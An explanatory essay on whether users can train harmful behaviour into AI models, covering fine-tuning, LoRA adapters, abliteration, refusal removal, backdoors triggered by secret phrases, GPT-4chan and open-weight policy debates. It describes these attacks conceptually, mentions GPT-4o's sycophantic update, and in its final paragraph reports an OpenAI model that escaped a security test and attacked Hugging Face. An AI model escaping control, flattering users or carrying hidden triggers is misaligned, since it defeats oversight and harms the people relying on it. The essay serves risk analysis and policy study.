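# Whether Ordinary Users Can Train Harmful Behaviour into AI Models, and How to Detect It Early

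## How people change an AI model after its release

An AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or the ones that generate images, is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* likens them to knobs and dials in a machine. The developer sets these through training, in which a program repeatedly compares the model's output with example data and adjusts the weights slightly each time. After release, customers and hobbyists can keep adjusting the weights, sometimes with the developer's help and sometimes without its knowledge, and some of them produce models that will assist with fraud, abuse or violence.

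How much an outsider can change a model depends on whether the developer publishes its weights. A closed model stays on the company's computers, and people can use it only through a chatbot or a programming interface. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, points out that the company can therefore update, restrict or withdraw the model, and can see who uses it for what. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and change, and the developer cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

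Developers of both open and closed models commonly use refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests. Companies that run closed models can also add external filters to check questions and answers, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that a person who downloads a model can trivially disable any such safeguard. That leaves refusal training as the main obstacle in a downloaded model, and its effects are stored in the weights, the same adjustable numbers that hold everything else the model has learned.

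### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. For a chatbot, each example holds a user's message and the answer the trainer wants, often with a general instruction in front. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as a search for the change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises the sum over all examples of

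−log p(answer | instruction, message; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the original weights and p for the probability that the model gives the wanted answer. The more probable the wanted answers, the smaller the sum. Nothing in the formula refers to what the answers contain, so a set of replies about parcel deliveries and a set of replies to would-be poisoners go through the same computation.

Adjusting every weight takes a great deal of memory, because the training program has to keep extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model consists of matrices, rectangular tables of weights that multiply an incoming list of numbers to give an outgoing one. Full fine-tuning may alter every entry in such a matrix, W₀. Hu and colleagues guessed that the useful alteration has a simple structure. They left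 W₀ as it was and added the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

B has as many rows as W₀ but only a few columns, and A has that same small number of rows but as many columns as W₀. This number, called the rank, limits how many independent patterns of change the pair can hold. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only A and B.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the size of the add-on as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. At rank 8, that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in the full matrix. The reduction can be much larger when the trainer adapts only some of a model's matrices. Hu and colleagues reduced the add-on to 35 megabytes for GPT-3, a 2020 model that filled 350 gigabytes. They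 calculated that a hundred customised versions would take up about 354 gigabytes in all, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

The file that holds A and B is called a LoRA adapter. It does nothing without its base model, but it is small enough to share easily. Its owner can also add BA to W₀ permanently, which produces a full-size model with no separate adapter to inspect.

### Three routes to altered weights

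Users have the most freedom with an open-weight model they have downloaded. They can fine-tune it, attach an adapter someone else made, or remove its refusals by abliteration. Abliteration edits the weights directly to suppress the internal activity associated with refusing, and it needs no new training examples. It can also damage the model's performance, according to *Guardrails Under Test*.

Hardly anyone can observe a person altering a downloaded model. The work requires no account with the developer and, after the download, no internet connection. NPR notes that developers cannot monitor what people ask a model on their own computers. People who rent computing power leave a customer record with the company that owns the machines, but otherwise the alteration becomes visible only if the person who made it shares it.

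People usually share altered models and adapters on model hubs, websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing supply of ready-made adapters on both sites, so many users of altered models don't need to train anything themselves. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) distinguishes the producers of uncensored models, whose refusal training someone has deliberately removed, from the redistributors who repackage them. Redistributors usually publish compressed copies, which store each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for an ordinary laptop. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies for every original, and the copies stay available under other accounts if the hub deletes the original. The hub's operator can see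 the files, descriptions and download counts, but not the conversations people have with the models on their own machines.

A customer of a fine-tuning service is watched much more closely. The company retrains its own model on the customer's data, keeps the weights, and gives the customer access to the result. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of harm, including hate, self-harm instructions and illicit advice, and blocks it from use if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft also screens the uploaded examples before training, and the training job fails if they contain harmful material above a set level of severity. A stricter screen stops more harmful datasets but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless datasets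 it wrongly flags. A company that hosts the tuned model can also moderate what people later ask it, which no developer can do for a model on a private laptop.

OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. Google still offers fine-tuning, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example. The customer picks an "adapter size", which influences how many numbers the training adjusts. Google also retrains open-weight models for a fee, including its own Gemma 4, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, so people may use a company's service to alter a model that they could also alter in private.

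The remaining route needs no technical step. Users can rate a chatbot's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer may later train on the ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model that used these ratings as an additional reward signal, a score that the model is trained to increase. When a user rates an answer from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it for training. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT on conversations without ratings unless the user opts out, as its *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains.

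Users who rate a chatbot's answers have far less control over the model than people who fine-tune it. The developer pools their ratings, decides whether and how to use them, and then gives the changed model to all its users. Only the developer can see both the ratings and the training, so a person who pressed thumbs-down cannot find out whether it made any difference, and outside researchers can do little more than compare the chatbot's answers before and after an update.

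### What prompts and memories do

A prompt is text that the model processes in one conversation, and it does not change the model's weights. The same is true of a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. NPR mentions requests written as poems as an example. Even when a jailbreak works, the next user gets an unchanged model.

Stored memories are easier to mistake for training, because the chatbot seems to have learned something. The service saves text about the user and supplies it again in later conversations. OpenAI has separate settings for memory and for training on a user's chats, and it doesn't use temporary chats to create memories or train models. A conversation can affect the model's weights only if the developer later includes it in a training run.

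Google Cloud advises customers to fine-tune a model when prompts do not produce the result they want consistently enough. The same reasoning applies to someone who wants to use a model for harm. A jailbreak may fail on the next request or after the next update, but a downloaded model that has been fine-tuned not to refuse will keep complying.

### Four results that are easy to confuse

People use "harmful fine-tuning" for several things, which differ in whether anyone meant harm, what the model can do afterwards, and whether a test would detect the change.

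The best-known change is removing a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then tested the models on 330 other requests from 11 categories that the developers' rules prohibited. Most of the refusals disappeared, including refusals of tasks unlike any of the ten examples. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by members of the same team, suggests that the training only uncovers undesirable behaviour the model already had. If so, a model without refusals can help with a crime only as far as the original model's knowledge and abilities allow.

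Adding a harmful skill to a model takes more work than removing its refusals. The UK AI Security Institute, with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, studied models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the original training data. Without its refusals, such a model will try to answer dangerous questions but still lacks the filtered knowledge. To add that knowledge, a user has to find the missing material and train the model on it. The institute reports that filtering withstood this kind of retraining more than ten times better than defences that developers add after training.

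Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on Alpaca and Dolly, popular collections of harmless instructions and answers. Both models then complied with more harmful requests than before, though the increase was smaller than after deliberate attacks. The researchers describe a hypothetical school that adapts a chatbot for its pupils, trusts the developer's safety work, and never checks whether the adapted chatbot is still safe. A separate term, emergent misalignment, refers to broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code.

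The hardest result to detect is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants for later use. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a customer-service model so that it refuses every harmful request in testing but complies whenever a message contains an odd phrase that only the contractor knows. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that in such a case the training data may look innocuous and the model may pass its evaluation because no tester happens to use the trigger. A standard set of harmful questions would expose missing refusals within minutes, but it may not reveal a backdoor. A few hundred malicious documents in a model's training data can be enough to create one, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

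One file can combine several of these. An adapter might remove a model's refusals and also teach it a criminal's working style.

### Four levels of evidence

An observer who knows that such an adapter exists still knows little about whether anyone has been harmed. Suppose someone fine-tunes a small open-weight model on several hundred old scam messages and uploads the adapter to a model hub. With the adapter attached, the model writes text messages that imitate a bank's fraud department.

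| Level of evidence | What an investigator would have for this adapter | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful tool is available | The file is on the hub, and a test confirms that it produces scam messages | Whether anyone wants it for fraud; a bank could use it to train its staff |
| It is advertised for harm | The uploader offers it in a chat group as a way to empty accounts | Whether the offer is serious and whether anyone took it up |
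| Its use is observed | A security firm finds the adapter running on a server that sends messages to bank customers | Whether anyone believed the messages |
| A victim or damage is documented | A customer loses money, and the police trace the message to that server | How many others there were |

Evidence does not always fit neatly into one level. A download count shows more than that a file was available, but it does not prove that anyone used it, since some people never open what they download and some downloads are automated. A forum post boasting about having used the adapter is weaker evidence than a server log.

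The best evidence also tends to come late. *Guardrails Under Test* calls arrests and prosecutions a lagging indicator, because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only the cases that led to a charge. Anyone trying to detect misuse early has to rely largely on files and advertisements, and will sometimes warn about a tool that nobody ever uses.

Even a documented victim is not enough to establish a technology's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Fraudsters wrote convincing bank messages long before language models existed. To attribute the customer's loss to the adapter, the police would need some reason to think that a message written by hand or by an ordinary chatbot would not have worked.

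## The forecast that community fine-tuning would spread harmful behaviour

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues gave the fullest statement of the forecast in December 2023, in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. They argued that fine-tuning would keep getting cheaper, that people would find ways to share the remaining cost, and that both trends would make open-weight models more dangerous. They mostly set aside fine-tuning services, because a company that runs one can filter the training data. They wrote mainly about models that did not yet exist.

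They start from a formula in earlier work on AI risk:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is how severe and common the sources of harm are. Exposure is how much people come into contact with them, and vulnerability is how badly people suffer when they do. For an adapter that writes fake bank messages, hazard would depend on how many such adapters are in use and how well they write. Exposure would depend on how many customers receive the messages, and vulnerability on how many of those customers hand over money.

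Chan and colleagues argue only about hazard, so their forecast could be right even if total harm does not rise. If hazard doubles and nothing else changes, risk doubles too. But if banks meanwhile halve the share of customers who fall for the messages, risk stays the same.

### Why cheaper fine-tuning would attract attackers

Their example is a small non-state group that wants to carry out a chemical attack. Such a group weighs what it would gain against what the attack would cost it:

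net benefit = B − C

The gain, B, comes from the group's motives, and Chan and colleagues assume that the price of fine-tuning does not affect those motives. A model that helps with the work lowers the group's cost, C, by some amount, a. Governments can use the same cheap methods to watch for attackers and deter them, which raises C by another amount, d. If a is larger than d, the net benefit rises by a − d, and groups whose net benefit was slightly below zero now have a reason to act. Not every group with a motive will do so, but Chan and colleagues write that "on net we should expect more actors to engage in malicious use".

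The number of additional groups depends on how many were already close to zero. Chan and colleagues illustrate the shift with a hypothetical curve and do not estimate this number. If most would-be poisoners face a much bigger obstacle than the lack of a coach, a modest fall in C will move very few of them past zero.

The claim that a is larger than d needs its own defence. Chan and colleagues consider an attacker's computing costs, programming and training data. Cheaper methods reduce the computing costs, and tutorials and free software cover most of the programming. Training data is a harder problem. They expected an attacker to remove a model's refusals easily, as Qi and colleagues had just done with ten examples, but they were much less sure that an attacker could find the material to teach a model something it did not know. They suggest that even a little help might matter, because small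 errors of method can ruin an attack, as happened to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. A group that asks a human expert for help also risks discovery by the police, a risk it avoids by using a model on its own computer.

On this account, governments gain less from cheaper fine-tuning. To deter an attacker, they have to find out who was responsible and then impose a penalty. Chan and colleagues think attribution usually fails because nobody had a sensor in the right place, a problem fine-tuning does not solve. When the difficulty is processing information, a state can already afford a large model. Cheaper training also does not make it easier to impose penalties across borders and jurisdictions.

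This part of the argument is persuasive about deterrence, but there are other kinds of defence. A software company that uses a fine-tuned model to find and repair its own vulnerabilities does not need to know who might have attacked it. Chan and colleagues concede that better defences could reduce the total damage even if there were more attacks.

### Why evaluation would fall behind

The other half of the forecast does not require an attacker. Many people might pool their computers over the internet to train a model, or combine models they have fine-tuned separately. Researchers had already merged a model tuned for a language with a model tuned for a task, and the result could perform the task in that language. Each contributor supplies only one part, but the combined model can do something that none of the parts could.

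Testing cannot be divided up as easily. Ten adapters for the same base model can form 45 pairs, and testing each adapter alone may not reveal what a pair can do. Chan and colleagues expect some of the resulting models to be capable enough to need the kind of evaluation that leading laboratories carry out, although they do not expect such projects to overtake those laboratories. In these evaluations, experts from several fields may spend weeks or months trying to make a model misbehave. Most people building the models would have legitimate reasons, such as wanting a chatbot suited to their own work, but little money for testing. Chan and colleagues doubt that a regulator could easily make them pay for it, since they would be scattered and perhaps anonymous. A separate organisation could test the models for them, but it might not keep up.

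This half of the argument assumes that evaluators cannot reliably find dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour before release. Chan and colleagues say that if evaluators could, the extra models would add no hazard. In 2023 nobody had tests that reliable, and automatic evaluation, which might have made them cheap to run, was at an early stage.

### Objections they answered and limits they admitted

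An obvious objection is that dangerous abilities will become cheap anyway. If training methods improve fast enough, anyone will be able to train a capable model from scratch, and open-weight models will make little difference. Chan and colleagues reply with a calculation. Take a reported cost of $100 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and suppose the cost of matching it halves every nine months. The time t, in months, until it reaches $1,000 is given by

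100,000,000 × 0.5^(t/9) = 1,000

which comes to about 150 months, or a little over 12 years. Society could use those years to develop antiviral drugs or tighten liability law. The answer is sensitive to the rate, which they took from research on image recognition. If costs halved every four months, the wait would be five and a half years.

They also considered whether large companies would benefit from cheap fine-tuning as much as hobbyists do. They argued that companies run short of people before computing power. OpenAI then had 375 employees, far fewer than the open-source community, and could pursue only so many projects at once.

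They wrote that the models of 2023 did not seem helpful for chemical attacks, their central example, and that the argument applied better to the next generation. An appendix, however, describes models connected to laboratory software as already "somewhat capable" of biological and chemical synthesis. They called large-scale merging of expert models highly speculative. They did not know whether attackers could get suitable training data or whether attack or defence would gain more, and wrote that the hazards "have not yet materialized".

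They also did not recommend ending open weights. Independent researchers need to fine-tune models to study them, small communities can adapt models to languages that no company will serve, and wide access limits the power of the few firms that would otherwise control the technology. They asked for research into models that resist harmful fine-tuning so that people could keep these benefits.

### GPT-4chan, an early case

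Eighteen months before the forecast, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had already fine-tuned a model on abusive material, used it on the public and shared it. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on 134.5 million posts from a board known for racism and conspiracy theories on the anonymous forum 4chan. Mellor (2022) reports in *This breaches every principle of human research ethics* that ten bots running the model, GPT-4chan, then wrote some 30,000 posts on the same board over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of everything posted there. Users suspected that a government agent or a team of people was behind the posts. The bots gave themselves away by posting blank messages. The model had learned to leave out text from people who posted only a picture, but the bots could not post pictures.

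Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion thread on the model's page, KCramer asked why it had seemed a good idea to let the model write so much unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, wanted the hub to restrict the model to registered researchers, as hospitals do with patient data. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first defended keeping the model. He said researchers could learn from it, the page carried clear warnings, and the company had switched off the tool for trying it in a browser.

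That position lasted only days. Hugging Face quickly released a feature to restrict access, then blocked downloads altogether. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the company could not find a licence or access system that would ensure the model was used only for research. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reported that people had already downloaded the model more than 1,400 times by then. A user in KCramer's thread also linked to a full copy on the Internet Archive.

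Kilcher asked critics for one concrete harm that people could not also have caused with GPT-2, the original GPT-J or a list of swear words. Opponents of the forecast have since pursued this question of marginal risk much further. The Gradient considered Kilcher's question irrelevant, because someone who releases a malware toolkit cannot defend it a few days later by noting that nobody has been hurt yet. The magazine also argued that Kilcher had saved work for anyone who could program but knew little about AI. However, Kilcher had not released the code for the bots, and most websites have logins that would have stopped them. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning the deployment.

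GPT-4chan reaches the third of the four levels of evidence. The tool was available and people observed its use, though the user was its maker and nobody documented a victim. The case best supports the forecast's claim that a release can't be undone, since the hub acted quickly but still could not recall the copies. It offers little support for the idea of a model as a coach. GPT-4chan imitated a style of abuse that the board's users already produced in large amounts, and a specialist took about three months to build it.

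### The same worry about stronger models

The 2023 caveat about models' weakness became less reassuring as models improved. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026; circulated in 2025 before journal publication) noted that companies were reporting that their closed models were approaching critical levels of risk, and that open-weight models trailed these by an estimated 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models might therefore soon reach the same levels without a company to supervise them.

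Casper and colleagues cite the 2023 forecast among the work they build on, but they say less about an attacker's costs and more about what developers lose when they publish the weights. OpenAI could withdraw its April 2025 update of GPT-4o when the model turned out to flatter users excessively, but it could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month at the time they wrote. They also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make the work more laborious. An open-weight model may also pass through several people in several countries before it reaches a user. Any of them could add a backdoor, and investigators might struggle to establish who was responsible.

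In the November 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) predicted that 2026 would be a "really big year" for open-weight models and their risks. Casper also said that the models' benefits to research and to the spread of power were hard to overstate, and perhaps necessary for any good future with AI.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured how much warning defenders get. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks against computer networks. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the gap as time to prepare before similar abilities may become available to people who can remove the safeguards and whom nobody can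 monitor.

The 12-year wait that Chan and colleagues calculated applies to someone who has to train a model from scratch, but waiting for a developer to publish one takes only months, at least for hacking. The AISI results are limited evidence for the forecast because the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute tested what the released models could do, not what users had trained into them.

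More than a hundred researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries discussed the issue in Singapore in May 2026. The resulting research priorities describe open-weight risks as spreading irreversibly across borders, and safeguards as fairly easy to remove. They link powerful open-weight models to many cases of misuse, whereas in 2023 the hazards had yet to materialise. The participants doubted that prevention would be enough, so they also called for work on how society can withstand misuse.

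### Four claims to check

The forecast combines several predictions, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for all.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining gets cheaper and more people do it | Falling prices for the same result, and more people publishing altered models | Growth that consists mostly of repackaged copies |
| Altered models outrun evaluation | Most of them reach users untested, or tests miss dangerous changes | A cheap, reliable test that hubs can run on every upload |
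| Malicious use rises | More documented crimes and abuse involving altered models | Criminals who stay with ordinary chatbots or older methods |
| Severe harm follows | Deaths or very large losses that investigators trace to an altered model | More misuse but little extra damage, or defences that keep pace |

Chan and colleagues argue for the first three claims and leave the fourth open because of their doubts about attack and defence. Forecasters have put the most numbers on the fourth claim, though none of these isolates altered models. A public prediction-market question on whether unsafe work by open-source AI developers will cause a disaster by 2028 stands at 62 per cent, but "disaster" is vague and open-source developers do much besides fine-tuning.

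The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, uses a firmer threshold of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert also gave this a 62 per cent chance, and the median member of the public gave it 35 per cent. But respondents most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, and less often deliberate weaponisation.

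Biology is the one area where experts have considered closed weights as a remedy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities. The study forecast that the risk would fall back almost to the baseline if governments required closed weights and protection against jailbreaks for the most advanced models, and made DNA suppliers screen their orders. This forecast covers all these measures together, so it doesn't give a separate figure for the risk from open weights.

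In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that misuse will rise but doubts that catastrophe will follow. He grants that anyone can download a model and retrain it to hack, and he expects billions of dollars in damage. But he thinks governments would then panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. He thinks the same should hold for biological attacks, because AI will double their effectiveness before it multiplies it a thousandfold, and the first small success would bring a crackdown. He admits that this reasoning has a serious weakness, because biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one while it would still serve as a warning.

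## The case that the added risk is small or unproven

About two months after Chan and colleagues published their forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that most studies of open-weight models had not shown how much danger the models add. They did not dispute that open weights cannot be recalled once released, that refusals are easy to remove, or that use is hard to monitor. Several worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, though the paper gives their own views and not their employers'.

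Some researchers judge an open-weight model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. On this view, a model that explains how to forge an invoice is alarming only if the forger could not easily have learned it elsewhere. The marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with. It might save a criminal a lot of time compared with a web search, but add very little compared with a closed chatbot that the same criminal could jailbreak. Chan and colleagues argued only about hazard, whereas assessing marginal risk also involves the defences that determine how much of a hazard reaches anyone.

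### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their method from computer security, where analysts describe an attack in detail before deciding how to defend against it. A complete assessment has six steps:

1. Name the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and what skills and money that person has.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, both technical and legal.
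4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add risk in spite of those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adopt them.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse that people commonly link to open models, and found six of them incomplete. For example, a 2023 study of bioterrorism explained clearly how an untrained person might obtain a pandemic virus, but it did not compare the model's help with what is already on the internet or consider controls on buying the raw materials. Two studies from early 2024 did make that comparison with the internet, and found that the language models of the time gave no significant advantage in finding the necessary information. An incomplete study may still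 be right about the danger. Kapoor and colleagues say only that it does not demonstrate an added risk on its own.

### Phishing and sexual deepfakes

Spear-phishing means sending scam messages tailored to the recipient. Kapoor and colleagues did not analyse this threat in full, but they covered most of it in their comments on a 2023 study by J. Hazell. The concern is that a fraudster with few skills could plan a campaign and have a language model write the messages. Such scams were common before language models, and Hazell gave examples of successful ones but did not estimate the total damage. Email services and operating systems already filter suspicious messages, and Kapoor and colleagues maintain that these filters work whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

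The case for added risk lacks evidence from the fourth step onward. Hazell did not examine whether someone could use an open-weight model to get past the filters. On the fifth step, defenders can use language models too. On the sixth, the argument assumes that existing filters will fail and that writing the messages used to be a significant expense, and Hazell tested neither assumption. The added risk is therefore unproven, but this does not show that it is small. Personalised messages may lack the repeated wording that helps filters recognise bulk mail, so the filters could be less reliable than Kapoor and colleagues suggest.

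The added risk looks even smaller when open models are compared with closed ones, which can also help people do harm. A closed chatbot will often write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice for a fraudster, because an accountant might make the same request. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about finding flaws in software, which both security staff and hackers ask models to do.

The same steps lead to a different answer for sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people made without their consent. Individuals or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram typically make them, targeting both people they know and public figures. The abuse is older than open-weight models. People used Photoshop for it, and by 2020 a Telegram bot running on simpler technology had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Social media companies can remove such images, and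 the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms, but the software that makes them runs on ordinary home computers and has spread widely.

Fine-tuning made it possible to train an open-weight image model to reproduce a particular person and share the result with people who could never have made a convincing fake themselves. A company with a closed model can block such requests, but users of an open one can easily get round the restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues cite real incidents and conclude that the added risk is considerable. They see little prospect of withdrawing the underlying models, many of which run on a phone or laptop, but they call a crackdown on specially tailored ones "feasible and warranted".

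That is a large concession to Chan and colleagues, because tailored models come from community fine-tuning. A model contributes less to a scam than to a convincing fake of a classmate, which used to take skill to make. Scam messages were always fairly easy to write, and they still have to get past a filter and deceive the reader, whereas the fake does harm as soon as someone shares it.

Propaganda is closer to phishing. Kapoor and colleagues expect spreading disinformation, which includes running fake accounts and evading moderators, to cost more than writing it. If writing makes up 5 per cent of a propagandist's expenses, a free model reduces the total by at most 5 per cent. The saving that Chan and colleagues called *a* is then small, and it would make the work worthwhile for few new propagandists.

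### What the US government decided

The US government soon applied the same test. In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights, and its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, collected 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence to decide either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. The agency considered restricting weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness, and it recommended monitoring, with no restrictions "at this time".

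NTIA wanted the government to monitor the risks of open models by supporting research, compelling audits where appropriate, setting thresholds for action and measuring how long open models take to match closed ones. If the risks rose, the government could restrict access. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict perfectly how well models will perform.

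The NTIA also conceded that evidence for a restriction might arrive only after developers had released the dangerous models. That would only delay the restriction of a closed model, but it could be too late to restrict an open one.

More than two years later, there is no sign of a general federal restriction on open weights. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary review that lets developers submit advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Roll Call, 2026). In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the review covered only closed models. A day later, Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering adding open-weight models. The administration had still not published the rules by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said that nobody outside could be sure which models they cover. If Axios was right, the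 review leaves out the models that the NTIA wanted the government to watch.

The government can act much faster on a closed model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose this control over access once they publish the weights.

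A restriction on American developers would also leave the Chinese models available. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbour for open models in the United States. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). However, Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026) reports that open weights are not among the 15 technologies the White House named in August as critical to national security.

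### Who decides what a model may answer

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a program that automates abliteration, defends unrestricted models on grounds that do not depend on measuring risk. He describes a language model as a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. He told NPR that criminals' use of unrestricted models is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He calls refusal training censorship, and told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine".

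He also objects that a very small number of companies decide what people may ask, which in his view creates a stifling intellectual climate. He expects powerful people to have unrestricted models in any case, and says that denying them to everyone else will "lock in power structures forever". He is therefore trying to keep Heretic available even if the large platforms remove abliterated models.

Kapoor and colleagues make a more moderate version of the argument. They compare developers of closed models to social media companies, which also decide on their own what large numbers of people can see and say. With open weights, a school or a newspaper in another country can set different limits. This is a good reason to let people change a model's rules, but it does not show that a model should have no rules.

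The comparison with a search engine is less convincing. A search company can remove results and see suspicious queries, but nobody can do either with a model on a private laptop. Models also respond to the person asking. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some abliterated models cheerfully encourage users who share a plan for a bomb, which worried him more than the instructions themselves. The comparison is even weaker when a model does part of the attacker's work by writing and testing the code.

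### Hubs as hosts of files

A hub such as Hugging Face can argue that it only stores files, and that any abuse happens after someone else downloads a model, runs it and decides what to do with the output. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish such hubs from platforms that run models for their customers, which at least know which models people are using and could help developers monitor them. Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing the security of computer networks, is a precedent. It is useful to both defenders and intruders, and it was available long before open-weight language models.

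Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model whose refusals have been removed is not necessarily designed for any of these purposes. In October 2026 the company deleted a model labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber" but left up others by the same uploader labelled only "unrestricted" or "abliterated". It did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model but not others marketed for attacks.

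Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering the finished product to everyone. He calls such collections "a natural magnet for the bad guys". The host's defence is stronger for a general-purpose model that many people might want for different reasons than for an adapter trained on photographs of one woman to produce sexual images of her, because the hub can often tell the adapter's purpose from the file's name and description.

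### What people gain from open weights

Some research is possible only with a model that outsiders can inspect, keep and change. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally. They also need the model to remain available so that others can repeat their experiments, and companies regularly retire closed models. One team simulating human behaviour online used models without safety filters because real people post abuse, which most closed models would have suppressed. Kapoor and colleagues also mention better performance in different languages, a benefit Chan and colleagues had acknowledged too. Banks and hospitals can fine-tune a model on confidential records without sending the records to anyone.

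The best recent example is from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model after the guardrails on American models hampered its defence. The attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a security test, with its own guardrails switched off. Willison (2026), a software blogger, called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. This is only one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but keeping the attacking model's weights private did not prevent the attack.

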